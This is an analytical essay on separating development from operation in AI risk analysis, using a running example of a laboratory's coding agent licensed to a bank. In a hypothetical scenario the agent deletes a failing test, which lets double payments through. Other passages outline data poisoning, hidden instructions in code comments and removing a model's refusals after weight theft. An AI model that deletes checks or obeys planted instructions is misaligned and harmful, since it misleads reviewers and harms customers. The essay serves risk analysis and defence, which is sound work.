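# Development and Operation in AI Risk Analysis: Who Belongs to Each, and When They Can Be Treated as One

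## What do development and operation mean in AI risk analysis?

Analysts who study the risks of an AI system usually divide its life into two settings, development and operation. The development context is where the system is designed, trained, modified and tested, and it includes the people and organisations who do this. The operational context is where the system does real work with real consequences, and it includes the people who run it, use it or are affected by it. Risk analysts assess what harm could occur, how likely and severe it would be, and who could prevent it. They distinguish between the two settings because the answers tend to differ.

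The terms "development" and "operation" come from software engineering, where companies long had one team write software and another run it. Debois, in *T-DOSE 2010*, a note on a joint talk with Kris Buytaert, says that developers usually handed over their code at the deadline, and an operations team scrambled to deploy something it knew nothing about. The remedy became known as DevOps. According to an account published by IT Revolution, a 2009 talk by John Allspaw on cooperation between the two sides prompted Debois to hold a two-day conference in Ghent late that year. Debois says in *InfoQ Interview 2012* that the name came about by accident, because "Agile System Administration Days" was too long for a Twitter hashtag and "DevOpsDays" fitted.

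DevOps joined the teams and their tools, but changing a program and running it remained different activities. *Developing and Operating Artificial Intelligence Models in Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Martínez-Fernández, Franch and colleagues, 2020) applies DevOps to AI in machines such as self-driving cars and factory robots, and it still describes two cycles. The development cycle improves the models and deploys them, while the operation cycle monitors the machines in use and sends data back. So even if a company completely integrates the two kinds of work, its risk analysts may still have two contexts to examine.

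### One system, from training to a bank

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human help, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. A laboratory that builds a software-writing agent might train it, test it in a sandbox, let its own engineers use it, and then license it to a bank.

The core of the agent is a model, a network of simple computing units. The model's weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections between those units. Training sets the weights. A program runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into pre-training, which takes weeks or months and gives the model its general knowledge, and post-training, which refines it for particular uses. For a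 software-writing agent, post-training might involve rewarding it each time its code runs correctly. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, is also part of post-training.

A model does very little on its own. The laboratory adds an interface, filters that block harmful requests, and connections to tools that turn the model from a text generator into an agent. The model and this added software together make up the system, so the same model with different tools is a different system and can carry different risks.

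The laboratory evaluates the agent before anyone relies on it. An evaluation tests, under set conditions, what a model can do or tends to do. For example, the engineers might give the agent an old program with a known bug and check whether it fixes the bug and whether it does anything unwanted, such as deleting the test that exposes the bug. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until the results meet their specifications.

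They run such tests in a sandbox, a bounded environment meant to limit what a system can affect while people train or test it. The idea is older than present-day AI. NIST's *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, includes a definition from 2000, under which an untrusted application runs with only an essential set of permissions and usually cannot touch the file system or the network. For AI the word has to cover more than permissions. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, require ways to monitor the system, to intervene and to preserve evidence as well as to isolate, and they write the whole apparatus as

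$$S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R).$$

In the laboratory's case, *U* is the system under test, the agent. *E* is its environment, such as a copy of a code base with invented bug reports, and *B* is the boundary, perhaps a virtual machine with no internet connection. *C* is whatever the testers can vary, such as which bugs they plant. *M* is the monitoring, *I* is the means of stopping a run, and *A* is the records that survive it. *R* is the residual risk that gets past the boundary despite the controls, for example through a download server the testers forgot to disconnect. Because the definition includes *R*, "we tested it in a sandbox" means that the testers tried to limit effects, without establishing how well the attempt worked.

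A regulatory sandbox is something different, despite the similar name. It is a framework in which a public authority supervises the development and testing of an AI system for a limited time, where appropriate in real-world conditions. This definition comes from the EU's 2024 AI Act, as reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A system in a regulatory sandbox may well be dealing with real people.

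Once the tests look good, the laboratory's engineers start to use the agent for their daily work. This is internal deployment, the use of a model for real work inside the company that developed it, whether or not the company ever releases it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) distinguishes internal deployment from external deployment, which makes a system available to customers or the public, and from development, in which people are building a tool that is not yet operational. An internally deployed system is already performing tasks and generating value. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) observes that frontier companies increasingly deploy highly capable models in-house to automate AI research and development.

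A release makes a model accessible to others, either as weights that anyone can download or through an interface to the developer's servers. Suppose the bank gets access through the interface, and its programmers set the agent to work on payment software. Release and deployment often coincide, but they are separate events. The laboratory deployed the agent when its own engineers began to rely on it, before any release, and a company could release weights that nobody uses. Official language does not always distinguish the two. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on the governance of internal deployment, finds that in most cases one could read "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release, and that some definitions explicitly include internal use.

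### The OECD's two phases

An influential distinction between development and operation comes from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation whose definition of an AI system closely matches the one in EU law. Its 2024 explanatory memorandum on that definition splits a system's life into a "build" phase before deployment and a "use" phase after it. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) adopt the same two phases and add that a system need not show every element of the definition in both. One of the Commission's examples is a spam filter, which learns during the building phase from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, then sorts new emails during the use phase.

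Development and operation do not correspond exactly to learning and running. Developers also run a model while building it, to evaluate versions of it, as the OECD notes in *What is AI?*, a commentary on the memorandum. The computation may be identical when the laboratory's agent repairs a bug in the sandbox and when it repairs one at the bank.

Some systems continue to learn in use, so the two phases are best taken as a description of the common case. The definition allows for such learning by stating that AI systems vary in their "levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment". The OECD mostly uses "adaptiveness" to mean that a system based on machine learning can continue to change its model after initial development, as a speech recogniser does when it adjusts to one person's voice. The European Commission adds that the adapted system may give a different result for the same input,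 and that a system can count as AI without being adaptive. The OECD also cautions that its diagram of the two phases shows only one possible relationship between them, because those who deploy a model may fine-tune it or keep training it during operation.

### What changes at the line

If development and operation don't differ in whether the system runs or learns, they must differ in some other way. Usually, the purpose of running the system, how far its effects reach, and who bears the consequences all change together between the two.

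Purpose is whether the activity is meant to improve the system or to get work done. In the sandbox, the agent's output matters as evidence about the agent, since nobody needs the bug repaired, whereas the bank needs the output itself. Purpose changes what a failure means, because a failed test gives useful information while a failed payment is a loss. It also changes how people behave, since testers look for failures and sensible operators try to avoid them.

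A system's reach is what it can affect from where it runs, through tools, networks, money, machines and people. Reach depends far more on the system's permissions and connections than on its weights. For example, an agent that deletes a file in a sandbox deletes only a copy, but the same agent with a bank's credentials might delete the bank's record of who owes money to whom.

The last change is in who bears the consequences. When a training run goes wrong, the laboratory loses time and computing power, whereas a fault in the payment software harms customers who never chose the agent and probably do not know it exists. Incident records give this some support. In MIT's overview of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, only 2% of incidents are classified as pre-deployment. However, a language model did the classification, and the reports are voluntary, so the figure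 also partly reflects which incidents outsiders hear about, and they may never hear about a mishap during a training run.

| Step | Context | Purpose | Reach | Who bears the consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Development | Improving the agent | Training computers and practice tasks | The laboratory |
| Sandbox test | Development | Learning what the agent does | Copies inside the boundary, plus anything that gets past it | The laboratory, while the boundary holds |
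| Use by the laboratory's engineers | Operational, with development continuing alongside | Getting the laboratory's work done, and often improving the agent too | The laboratory's real code and internal systems | The laboratory first, later perhaps its customers |
| Licence to the bank | Operational at the bank; development continues at the laboratory | Getting the bank's work done | The bank's code and, through it, payments and accounts | The bank and its customers |

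The sandbox and the bank differ on every point in the table, and in-house use falls between them. The agent is now doing real work, but much of the damage from an error would fall first on the company that built it. The agent's reach also doesn't grow steadily from one row to the next. Kwon and Casper point out that companies often run internal models with reduced safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions designed to comply with any request. They add that companies can give these models powers that no customer's version has, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to start training runs, so the agent on the laboratory's own network may be able to affect more than the agent at the bank.

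The changes can also happen separately in other cases. A leak in the sandbox widens the system's reach while it is still being tested. A music service that learns from each listener as it plays is improving while it does its job. In cases like these, the label "development" or "operation" is of little use, and an analyst does better to ask about purpose, reach and consequences separately.

### Stage, context and actor

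People use "development" and "operation" to refer to lifecycle stages, contexts and actors, which causes a good deal of confusion. A lifecycle stage describes when something happens, and an actor is who does it. A context is the set of conditions around the system, meaning what it is connected to and what depends on its output.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) lists the usual stages: plan and design, collect and process data, build or adapt the model, test it, make it available for use, operate and monitor it, and retire it. It adds that these stages are often iterative and do not necessarily happen in order. For example, the laboratory is probably training the next version of the agent in the month when the bank switches the current one on. Knowing the stage does not settle the context either, because "testing" covers both a run on copied code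 in a sealed machine and a two-week trial on the bank's live payments, where a mistake would cost real people money.

The OECD separates AI actors, who play an active role in the system's lifecycle, from the larger group of stakeholders, which includes anyone the system affects. The bank is an AI actor and its customers are stakeholders. Risk analysis needs a broader definition of "actor", because an attacker who hides instructions for the agent in a code comment may matter as much as any employee. This broader definition excludes the system itself but covers any person, team, organisation or attacker who can suffer a harm or whose decisions can cause or prevent one.

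Not every scheme follows that last convention. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected 1,612 risks from 65 existing classifications and coded each by cause and timing. The sources attributed 41% of the risks to AI systems and 39% to humans. They placed 62% after deployment and 13% before it, and did not clearly specify a time for the remaining quarter. Coding cause and timing separately is sound practice, and it lets a reader find, for example, every human error before deployment. But timing is not a substitute for context. The laboratory's engineers and the bank's programmers both use an agent that someone has trained and deployed, so both cases would count as "post-deployment", although the agent's safeguards, its reach and the people exposed to it could all differ.

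Developer and operator are roles, and one organisation can hold both. A developer trains or modifies the model, and an operator runs the system for real work. In the example, the laboratory is the developer throughout. It also becomes an operator on the day its engineers start to rely on the agent, and is then in both contexts at once. If the bank fine-tuned the agent on its own code, it would also be a developer with respect to that change. NIST's framework for managing AI risk divides the roles much more finely. EU law uses "provider" and "deployer" for roles that resemble these two without matching them exactly. In the definitions that the European Commission reproduces, "operator" covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and others, so a bank's engineers and its lawyers can mean different companies by "the operator".

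## Which actors belong to development and which to operation?

The terms "developer" and "operator" cover the laboratory and the bank well enough, but a real system involves many more people. *Appendix A* of the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance that NIST released in January 2023, describes ten groups of tasks and five other kinds of party, from outside vendors to the general public.

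Each group is a set of tasks, so the same person can appear in several groups. Domain experts appear under design, deployment and operation, and designers are also among the people who monitor the running system. It is therefore safer to assign each task to a context first and then ask who performs it.

### The task groups in the NIST framework

Design and development tasks belong to the development context. Design actors set the system's objectives and collect and document its data, and NIST makes them responsible for ensuring that the system is lawful and fit for purpose. Development actors create or select the model, then train, calibrate and test it. At the laboratory, these actors are the product managers, data engineers and machine learning researchers. They can inspect the training data, the weights and every failed test, and can change all of it, but they can see little of the bank.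 The engineer who decided to reward the agent whenever its code ran correctly probably did not know that some of that code would move money.

Deployment tasks are harder to classify. NIST describes them as decisions about how an organisation will use the system, and they include running a pilot, checking that the system works with older software, and ensuring regulatory compliance. At the bank, the team that connects the agent to the payment code does this work. The team cannot alter the weights, but it decides which files the agent can read, which credentials it holds and whether a person must approve its changes. A pilot can run on copied code or on live payments, so an analyst has to assign each deployment task to development or operation according to what it affects.

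The people who perform operation and monitoring tasks clearly belong to operation. They run the system and regularly assess its output and effects. They see the agent's actual assignments, the changes that programmers rejected and the complaints received, while the laboratory may see none of this. They can restrict the agent or switch it off, but if the fault is in the model, they usually have to wait for the laboratory to repair it.

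Other groups work in both development and operation. The largest is testing and evaluation, which NIST calls TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. During development, this group checks the model, and at deployment it checks the whole system in its new surroundings. In operation, its work includes tracking incidents, looking for unexpected behaviour and giving redress to people the system has harmed. Ideally, NIST says, the people who verify and validate a system are different from those who test and evaluate it. NIST's *Audience* (2023) describes separating the people who build and use models from those who verify them as best practice. Human factors specialists, domain experts and impact assessors also work in both development and operation.

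Whether procurement and governance actors belong to development or operation depends on which organisation the analyst is examining. The bank's procurement staff work before the agent arrives, but they belong to operation because they decide what the bank will rely on. They see the contract and whatever the laboratory disclosed, and they can refuse to buy. Governance actors are the senior managers and board members who hold legal responsibility for their organisation, so the laboratory's board answers for development and the bank's board for operation. Similarly, the laboratory is a "third-party entity" only from the bank's point of view. NIST warns that third-party technology may be opaque, and that the supplier's risk tolerance may not match that of the organisation using it.

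End users and affected people belong to the operational context. The bank's programmers are end users and have some power to reject the agent's work. The bank's customers are affected people who may never interact with the agent. They have the least power of anyone on the list, although NIST includes members of affected communities among design actors, which would give some customers influence before the agent reached their accounts.

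NIST has not yet replaced the 2023 text, but version 1.0 "is being revised", according to its main page on the *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST's *Super intelligence* topic page, modified in September 2026 and headed with the agency's new term for AI, still lists the framework under its old name. The revision may affect the list of actors. The White House told NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the introduction to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and the appendix names experts in diversity and inclusion among design actors. That instruction does not concern the division between building a system and running one.

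NIST's work in 2026 does bear on that division. In April it released a concept note for guidance aimed at operators of critical infrastructure, and in May it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces the resulting report, lists clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users as future work. An analyst can therefore rely on NIST for a good account of who does what, but not for an answer to who must act when something goes wrong.

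### One label, different parties

EU law uses far fewer roles. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models, a provider develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. The AI Act defines providers of AI systems similarly, so a company can be a provider without having trained anything. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the phrase "have an AI system developed" leaves unclear how much control over outsourced work makes the customer a provider. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity.

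*Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, from the software industry association BSA, proposes three roles. Developers create models or complete systems, integrators build someone else's model into an application, and deployers use the result for a business purpose. MIT's list, on pages such as *AI Developer (General-Purpose AI)*, has seven actors: developers of general-purpose AI, developers of specialised AI, deployers, users, infrastructure providers, governance actors and affected stakeholders.

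Suppose a software firm builds the laboratory's agent into a product for managing payment code, and the bank uses that product on a cloud company's machines. The four schemes would label the parties roughly as follows.

| Party | NIST | EU AI Act | BSA | MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Design and development; a third party to the bank | Provider | Developer | Developer of general-purpose AI |
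| Software firm | Deployment, as a system integrator; a third party to the bank | Provider of the product | Integrator | Probably developer of specialised AI |
| Bank | Deployment, operation and monitoring | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |
| Bank's programmers | End users | Staff of the deployer | Staff of the deployer | Users |
| Cloud company | A third party | A supplier with no role of its own | No separate role | Infrastructure provider |
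| Bank's customers | Affected individuals | No operator role | Consumers | Affected stakeholders |

The schemes agree that the laboratory belongs to development and the bank to operation, but they differ over the parties in between. The term "deployer" causes the most confusion. In EU law and in BSA's paper, it means an organisation that uses a system. NIST's deployment group also includes the integrators who install it. In *Global AI Governance*, Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer use "deployers" for companies that adapt a general-purpose model to a specific use, sometimes by fine-tuning it. Under their definition, a rule that "deployers must test for new risks" would cover a company that retrains a model's weights, but under BSA's it might cover only that company's customer.

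The term "developer" has a similar problem. BSA puts a company that trains a general-purpose model in the same category as one that sells finished human resources software, although only the seller of the finished software knows what its system is for. MIT separates the two. The EU also uses the term "downstream provider". The definition reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, covers any provider that integrates a model into a system, including one that made the model itself, so a laboratory that sells a chatbot built on its own model counts as a downstream provider.

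BSA argues for separate roles because each company knows different things. Developers know how they built a model but generally not how others use it. Integrators know what they changed but usually cannot directly see the original training or the later use. Deployers know how they use the model but typically know little about its training. BSA concludes that lawmakers should give each company only duties that fit its information and position, much as privacy law distinguishes companies that decide how to use personal data from those that process it on instruction.

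This helps an analyst decide whom to question about what, but it is weaker as an argument about duties. It also suits an association whose members would otherwise bear more responsibility. What a company knows depends partly on what others are required to tell it. A laboratory that cannot see how the bank uses its agent could require incident reports as a condition of the licence, and a legislator could require suppliers to disclose known faults.

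### Actors who fit neither side well

The Bundesnetzagentur's list of roles under the EU AI Act's umbrella term "operator" does not include testers or cloud hosts. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that real value chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the roles in the Act.

An outside evaluator who tests the agent before release works in the development context without being the developer. The laboratory decides how much the evaluator can see, and may offer a few weeks with the finished agent or full access to weights and training records. Evaluators can report what they find, but they cannot normally repair the model or stop its release. They do control the test, so if they forget to disconnect a server and the agent reaches a stranger's computer, they have helped cause the harm, even if the Act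 exempts some of their work as research and testing. An evaluator who later audits the agent at the bank works in the operational context, where the evidence is about how the bank actually uses the agent.

A cloud company can take part in development and operation at once, training the laboratory's next model in one building and running the bank's agent in another. It knows who rents its machines and how heavily they use them, though it may know little about what the model is doing. Its main power is crude, but the ability to stop a training run or a live service by suspending an account is reason enough to include it in the analysis. CERRE notes that the AI Act's rules on cooperation cover not only operators of high-risk systems but also their input suppliers. High-risk systems, such as recruitment tools, are those that face the Act's strictest requirements for permitted uses.

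Integrators can change the risk without changing the model's weights. The software firm in the example might only connect the agent to the bank's payment system, but this gives the agent access that the laboratory never tested. Designing and testing that connection is development work on the system, even though the firm did not develop the model. Once the bank relies on the product, the same firm may monitor it and answer support calls, which are operational tasks.

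Companies that fine-tune models have a stronger claim to be developers, because they change the weights. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) treats "fine-tuners" as a separate category from model providers, integrators and deployers. BSA counts some of them as integrators, and Hacker and colleagues count most of them as deployers. For risk analysis, a company that fine-tunes a model counts as the developer of its own change. It knows what data it added, and only it can test the result before use, while the original laboratory may never learn that the new version exists.

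### How an operator becomes a developer

EU law has rules for such changes of role, but they do not depend on who holds the model weights. Article 25 of the AI Act, reproduced with the July 2026 amendments on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. Hacker and colleagues list three ways a deployer can become a provider under it: putting its name or trademark on an existing high-risk system, significantly modifying such a system, or using general-purpose AI for a high-risk purpose such as recruitment or medical diagnosis.

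The Act's term for the second route is "substantial modification". Under the definition on the *Article 3* page of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's website about the Act, this is a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements). The change must also affect compliance with those requirements or alter the system's intended purpose. An update that the provider planned and assessed in advance would not count, even if it altered many weights.

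The bank could therefore become a provider without doing any technical work. If its managers used the software-writing agent to rank job applicants, the bank would have given the system a high-risk purpose, though the weights and code might stay the same. Conversely, fine-tuning the agent on the bank's own code would make the bank a developer in the ordinary sense but might not change its legal role. An analyst therefore cannot tell from the list of providers who altered the model's behaviour.

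When the provider role moves, the new provider can become responsible for a system before it knows enough about it. The EU addressed this in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended Article 25. The original provider ceases to be the provider of that specific system, but it must cooperate with the new provider, where relevant by supplying sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. However, a provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The laboratory could therefore avoid this duty by adding one sentence to the licence, and the bank would have to prove the safety of a model it knows very little about.

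The amended article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies models, tools, services or components for it. The agreement must specify the information and technical access that the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models are exempt. The requirement could cover a cloud company as a supplier. None of this applies yet, because the same regulation postponed the relevant part of the Act to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law covers.

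General-purpose models have a separate test. The Commission's guidelines, which its FAQ summarises, measure a modification by its compute, the number of arithmetic operations that the training takes. If $C_0$ is the compute that went into the original model and $C_m$ is the compute of the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

$$C_m > \tfrac{1}{3}\,C_0.$$

To become the provider of a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations, the level above which the Act presumes the most advanced capabilities, a modifier would have to use more than about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. The Commission's indicative threshold for a general-purpose model is $10^{23}$, so a company could use over thirty times that much compute to change a large model and still not become its provider. A company that does become the provider has to document only its modification and the new training data.

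The threshold applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that further training by the original provider is always part of the same model's lifecycle, whether before or after release. The laboratory must keep its documentation up to date, but it could retrain the agent heavily without legally creating a new model. The bank would therefore be unwise to assume that last year's test results still hold.

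This approach gives companies certainty and spares small firms from duties written for the largest laboratories, but compute is a poor measure of danger. Hacker and colleagues made this objection, before the guidelines appeared, to a Californian proposal that would have treated anyone spending more than $10 million on fine-tuning as a developer. A company can change a model's risks without a large investment, for example by removing its safety layers. The guidelines may leave some room for such cases. *General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, treats the one-third figure as a rule of thumb for the broader test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's FAQ instead presents the figure as the trigger. It adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act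 authoritatively.

Risk analysts should treat anyone who makes even a small change to a model's weights as a developer, with a developer's duty to test, because such a change can undo a safeguard on which every later user depends. They do not have to wait for the court to do this. Hacker and colleagues take a similar position on testing. They would exempt ordinary fine-tuners from the full duties of a provider but still require them to check that they have not made the risks worse.

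### Attackers on each side

Attackers can also act in development or in operation. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), a NIST draft, classifies attacks by lifecycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks against agents, and is accepting comments on it until 18 December.

Data poisoning is an attack on development in which the attacker plants material in a model's training data. For instance, someone could publish hundreds of code samples in which the same harmless-looking comment always precedes a weak encryption setting. If the laboratory collected them for training, the agent might learn the pattern and reproduce it months later in the bank's software. The damage would occur in operation, although the laboratory had the best chance of finding the poisoned samples. The bank, which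 would suffer the loss, may never have had access to the data.

Theft of weights usually belongs to development too, because the laboratory holds them, although copies on the servers that answer customers need the same protection. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that a developer who publishes weights loses the ability to monitor use, update filters and revoke access, which it has when people use the model through its interface. A theft would have much the same effect. Someone with a private copy can also fine-tune away the model's refusals, becoming both its developer and its operator.

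Misuse of a running system is an operational attack. A paying customer might ask the agent to write malicious software, or an outsider might hide instructions in a file that the bank's agent will read. The laboratory can close the customer's account, but the outsider has no account, so the bank has to rely on limiting what its agent may do and monitoring it.

The same text can be used in either kind of attack. An instruction in a public code comment is an operational attack if the bank's agent reads it while working and obeys. If the laboratory gathers the comment into its training data, it may become a poisoning attack. The attacker doesn't need to know or care which happens. An analyst can use the context to identify who could have stopped the attack.

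Developers also have to anticipate operational attackers before operation begins. Zhang argues that tests before release often leave their assumptions about the attacker unstated, and proposes describing each attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the subject, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. A test in which a novice spends an afternoon with the agent is weak evidence of what a well-funded group could do in a year. If the laboratory states which attacker it assumed, the bank can judge whether the test covered anyone resembling its own likely attackers.

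### The actors around the bank's agent

The table below applies these distinctions to the running example. Power and exposure have separate columns because they often belong to different people. MIT similarly ranks its actors separately by responsibility and by vulnerability.

| Actor | Context | What it knows | What it can change | What it stands to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Development; also operation when its own engineers rely on the agent | Training data, weights and test results; little about the bank | Weights, filters and customers' access | Money and reputation; its own code if it uses the agent |
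| Outside evaluators | Development before release; operation if they audit live use | Whatever access the laboratory or the bank grants | The test and its boundary | Reputation, and liability if a test causes damage |
| Cloud company | Both | Who is using its machines, and how much | Whether the machines keep running | Revenue, and the security of other customers |
| Software firm | Development of the product; operation when it monitors or supports it | Its own changes and connections | Tools, permissions and default settings | Contracts and reputation |
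| Bank's managers and technical staff | Operational; also development if they fine-tune the model | Real tasks, errors and complaints; little about training | Credentials, approvals, and whether to use the agent at all | Money, legal penalties and customers' trust |
| Bank's programmers | Operational | The code in front of them | Which of the agent's changes to accept | Time, and blame for faults they missed |
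| Bank's customers | Operational | Probably not that the agent exists | Almost nothing, beyond complaining or leaving | Payments, savings and private data |
| Data poisoner | Development, with harm in operation | Where the laboratory is likely to collect data | A small part of what the model learns | Little unless someone traces the data |
| Thief of the weights | Development at the moment of theft; then both | The model itself | Everything in the stolen copy | Prosecution |
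| Misuser or author of hidden instructions | Operational | How the agent responds to requests or files | What the agent reads and attempts | A closed account, or prosecution |

These rows describe one arrangement and would change if the arrangement did. If the laboratory published the weights, it could no longer cut off someone who misused the model, and the bank could modify the model without asking anyone. If the bank then ran the agent on its own machines, the cloud company would no longer appear on the bank's side of the table, and the bank's staff would become responsible for protecting and stopping those machines.

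## What does a risk analysis gain by keeping the two apart?

The bank can restrict the agent, but only the laboratory can retrain it, and the laboratory sees little of the bank. An analyst who puts everyone into one list of actors can easily overlook this, because together the actors seem to know and control everything. Keeping development and operation apart makes the analyst ask how each side learns what it needs from the other. Engineers who study accidents in aircraft and chemical plants have worked on that problem for decades, and researchers have recently begun to apply their methods to AI.

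### Safety as a problem of control

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Nancy Leveson argues that safety engineering's traditional search for the part that broke is no longer enough, because in many accidents the parts work as designed and the trouble lies in how they interact. One of her examples is the 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Operators restarting a reactor after maintenance warmed it with ethylbenzene, which reacted with the catalyst pellets and produced gas. A protection system closed the gas outlet, as designed, to keep liquid out of the flare. The pressure then rose too fast for the relief devices, and the reactor exploded, although no safety device had failed beforehand.

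Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a matter of control. A system stays safe as long as something keeps its behaviour within certain constraints, such as a maximum pressure. A controller, which may be a person, a program or a management team, acts on a process and receives feedback from it. It also has a "process model", a picture of the process's state. If that picture is wrong or out of date, an accident can happen even when nothing is broken. At Moerdijk the operators thought that the alarms and pressure swings were normal and that the reactor was starting too slowly, so they added heat. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls enforce the constraints, rather than on the probability and severity of failures.

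A programmer at the bank who reviews the agent's changes is a controller in this sense. Accepting or rejecting a change is the control action, and the changed code and its test results are the feedback. If the programmer believes the agent never touches the tests, their process model is wrong, and a clean test result will be misleading.

Control loops also form hierarchies. The bank's managers control the programmers by setting rules for review, and regulators control the managers. Leveson's general control structure has two such hierarchies, one for development and one for operation. Both run from legislatures through regulators, courts, insurers and industry associations to company management. The development hierarchy then continues down to the people who design and test the system, and the operational one to the people and automated controllers that run it. Different authorities can oversee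 the two. In US aviation, one group at the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft types and another supervises the airlines. A manufacturer may directly control only the development of an aircraft, but the passengers' safety depends on both hierarchies.

### What has to pass between development and operation

Developers have to give operators their design assumptions and operating limits, including the conditions under which the safety analysis holds and the procedures that keep the system within those conditions. Operators have to send back incident reports and observations of actual use, including near misses and the shortcuts people take.

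*Integrating Safety into System Engineering*, a chapter of Leveson's 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*, describes a specification with a place for both kinds of information. Assumptions about the environment and known limitations appear near the top, beside the system's goals, and link to the design decisions that depend on them. The last of the seven levels, "Operations", is the interface between development and operations, and can hold user manuals, audit procedures, training materials, and the error reports and change requests that come back. The chapter calls for a new or updated safety analysis whenever the system or its environment changes, or when engineers reuse a component in a different system. Connecting the laboratory's agent to a bank's payment code would count as reuse.

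Suppose the laboratory's testers notice that the agent occasionally deletes a test it cannot pass. They decide this is tolerable because a person will read every change, and record the decision in an internal report that the bank never sees. After a few good months, the bank's managers allow changes of fewer than ten lines without review. One night the agent breaks the check against duplicate payments and deletes the four-line test that exposes the mistake. By morning the bank has charged several thousand customers twice.

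The agent did something the laboratory knew it might do, and the managers made a reasonable decision with the information they had. An analyst who examined only the laboratory would find a known quirk with a sensible safeguard, and one who examined only the bank would find a modest exception for small changes. Comparing the laboratory's assumption with the bank's practice reveals the hazard. Making this comparison possible is the main benefit of keeping the two contexts apart, but it depends on the analyst also examining how they connect.

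The same thing happened at Moerdijk. Scientists had shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody retested it. Leveson proposes using the assumptions in a safety analysis as leading indicators, warning signs that people can monitor before a loss. Shell could have checked for changes in the catalyst. The bank could have tracked the share of the agent's changes that no person had read, if the laboratory had explained why that number mattered.

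Now suppose information fails to travel in the other direction. The laboratory releases an update that makes the agent more likely to make mistakes in currency conversions. The bank's programmers notice within days, reject the bad changes and write the conversions themselves. They do not consider this an incident, because no customer has lost anything, and their contract is with the software firm that supplied the product. The laboratory sees only that usage is rising, so its engineers leave the training as it is. Six months later a smaller bank, with fewer people to check the agent's work, sends a batch of payments in the wrong currency.

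The first bank's controls worked, but its careful programmers unintentionally hid the fault from the only people who could remove it. Shell had a similar warning, but owning all the plants did not guarantee that designers at one would learn from incidents at another. According to Leveson, the changed catalyst had already caused incidents at other Shell installations, where special conditions prevented an explosion. She could not tell from the accident report whether the information ever entered Shell's safety records, or whether the Moerdijk designers saw it and thought it did not apply to them.

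There is some evidence that analysing control in this way finds hazards that older techniques miss. Leveson describes how two expert teams analysed the same gas-removal system at a fertiliser plant, using only information from before it began operating. One team used HAZOP, an established technique that looks for deviations from intended operating conditions. That team generated 436 actions but missed a problem with a valve cutoff that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. The other team used STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is built on STAMP, and anticipated the causes with less than half the people and time. The comparison covers only one plant, and Leveson developed the method she is reporting on. It also tested STPA as a whole, so it does not measure how much the division into two hierarchies contributes.

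### Applying the method to AI

STPA has four steps. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, draw the control structure, look for unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause each one. A control action can be unsafe because it is missing when needed, given when not needed, or wrong in its timing or duration. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) suggests that timing and duration may be especially difficult with AI, which can act much faster than the people supervising it.

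Barrett and colleagues compiled a table of AI-related causes that safety staff can use as prompts in the fourth step, and demonstrated it on an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They deliberately use a simple control structure, in which a human controller supervises a process that contains an AI system and can observe and act on that process. They examine only the operating phase, and leave out design, development and the layers of management and regulation above the controller. They say they have not yet fully addressed systems that modify their own training process or architecture.

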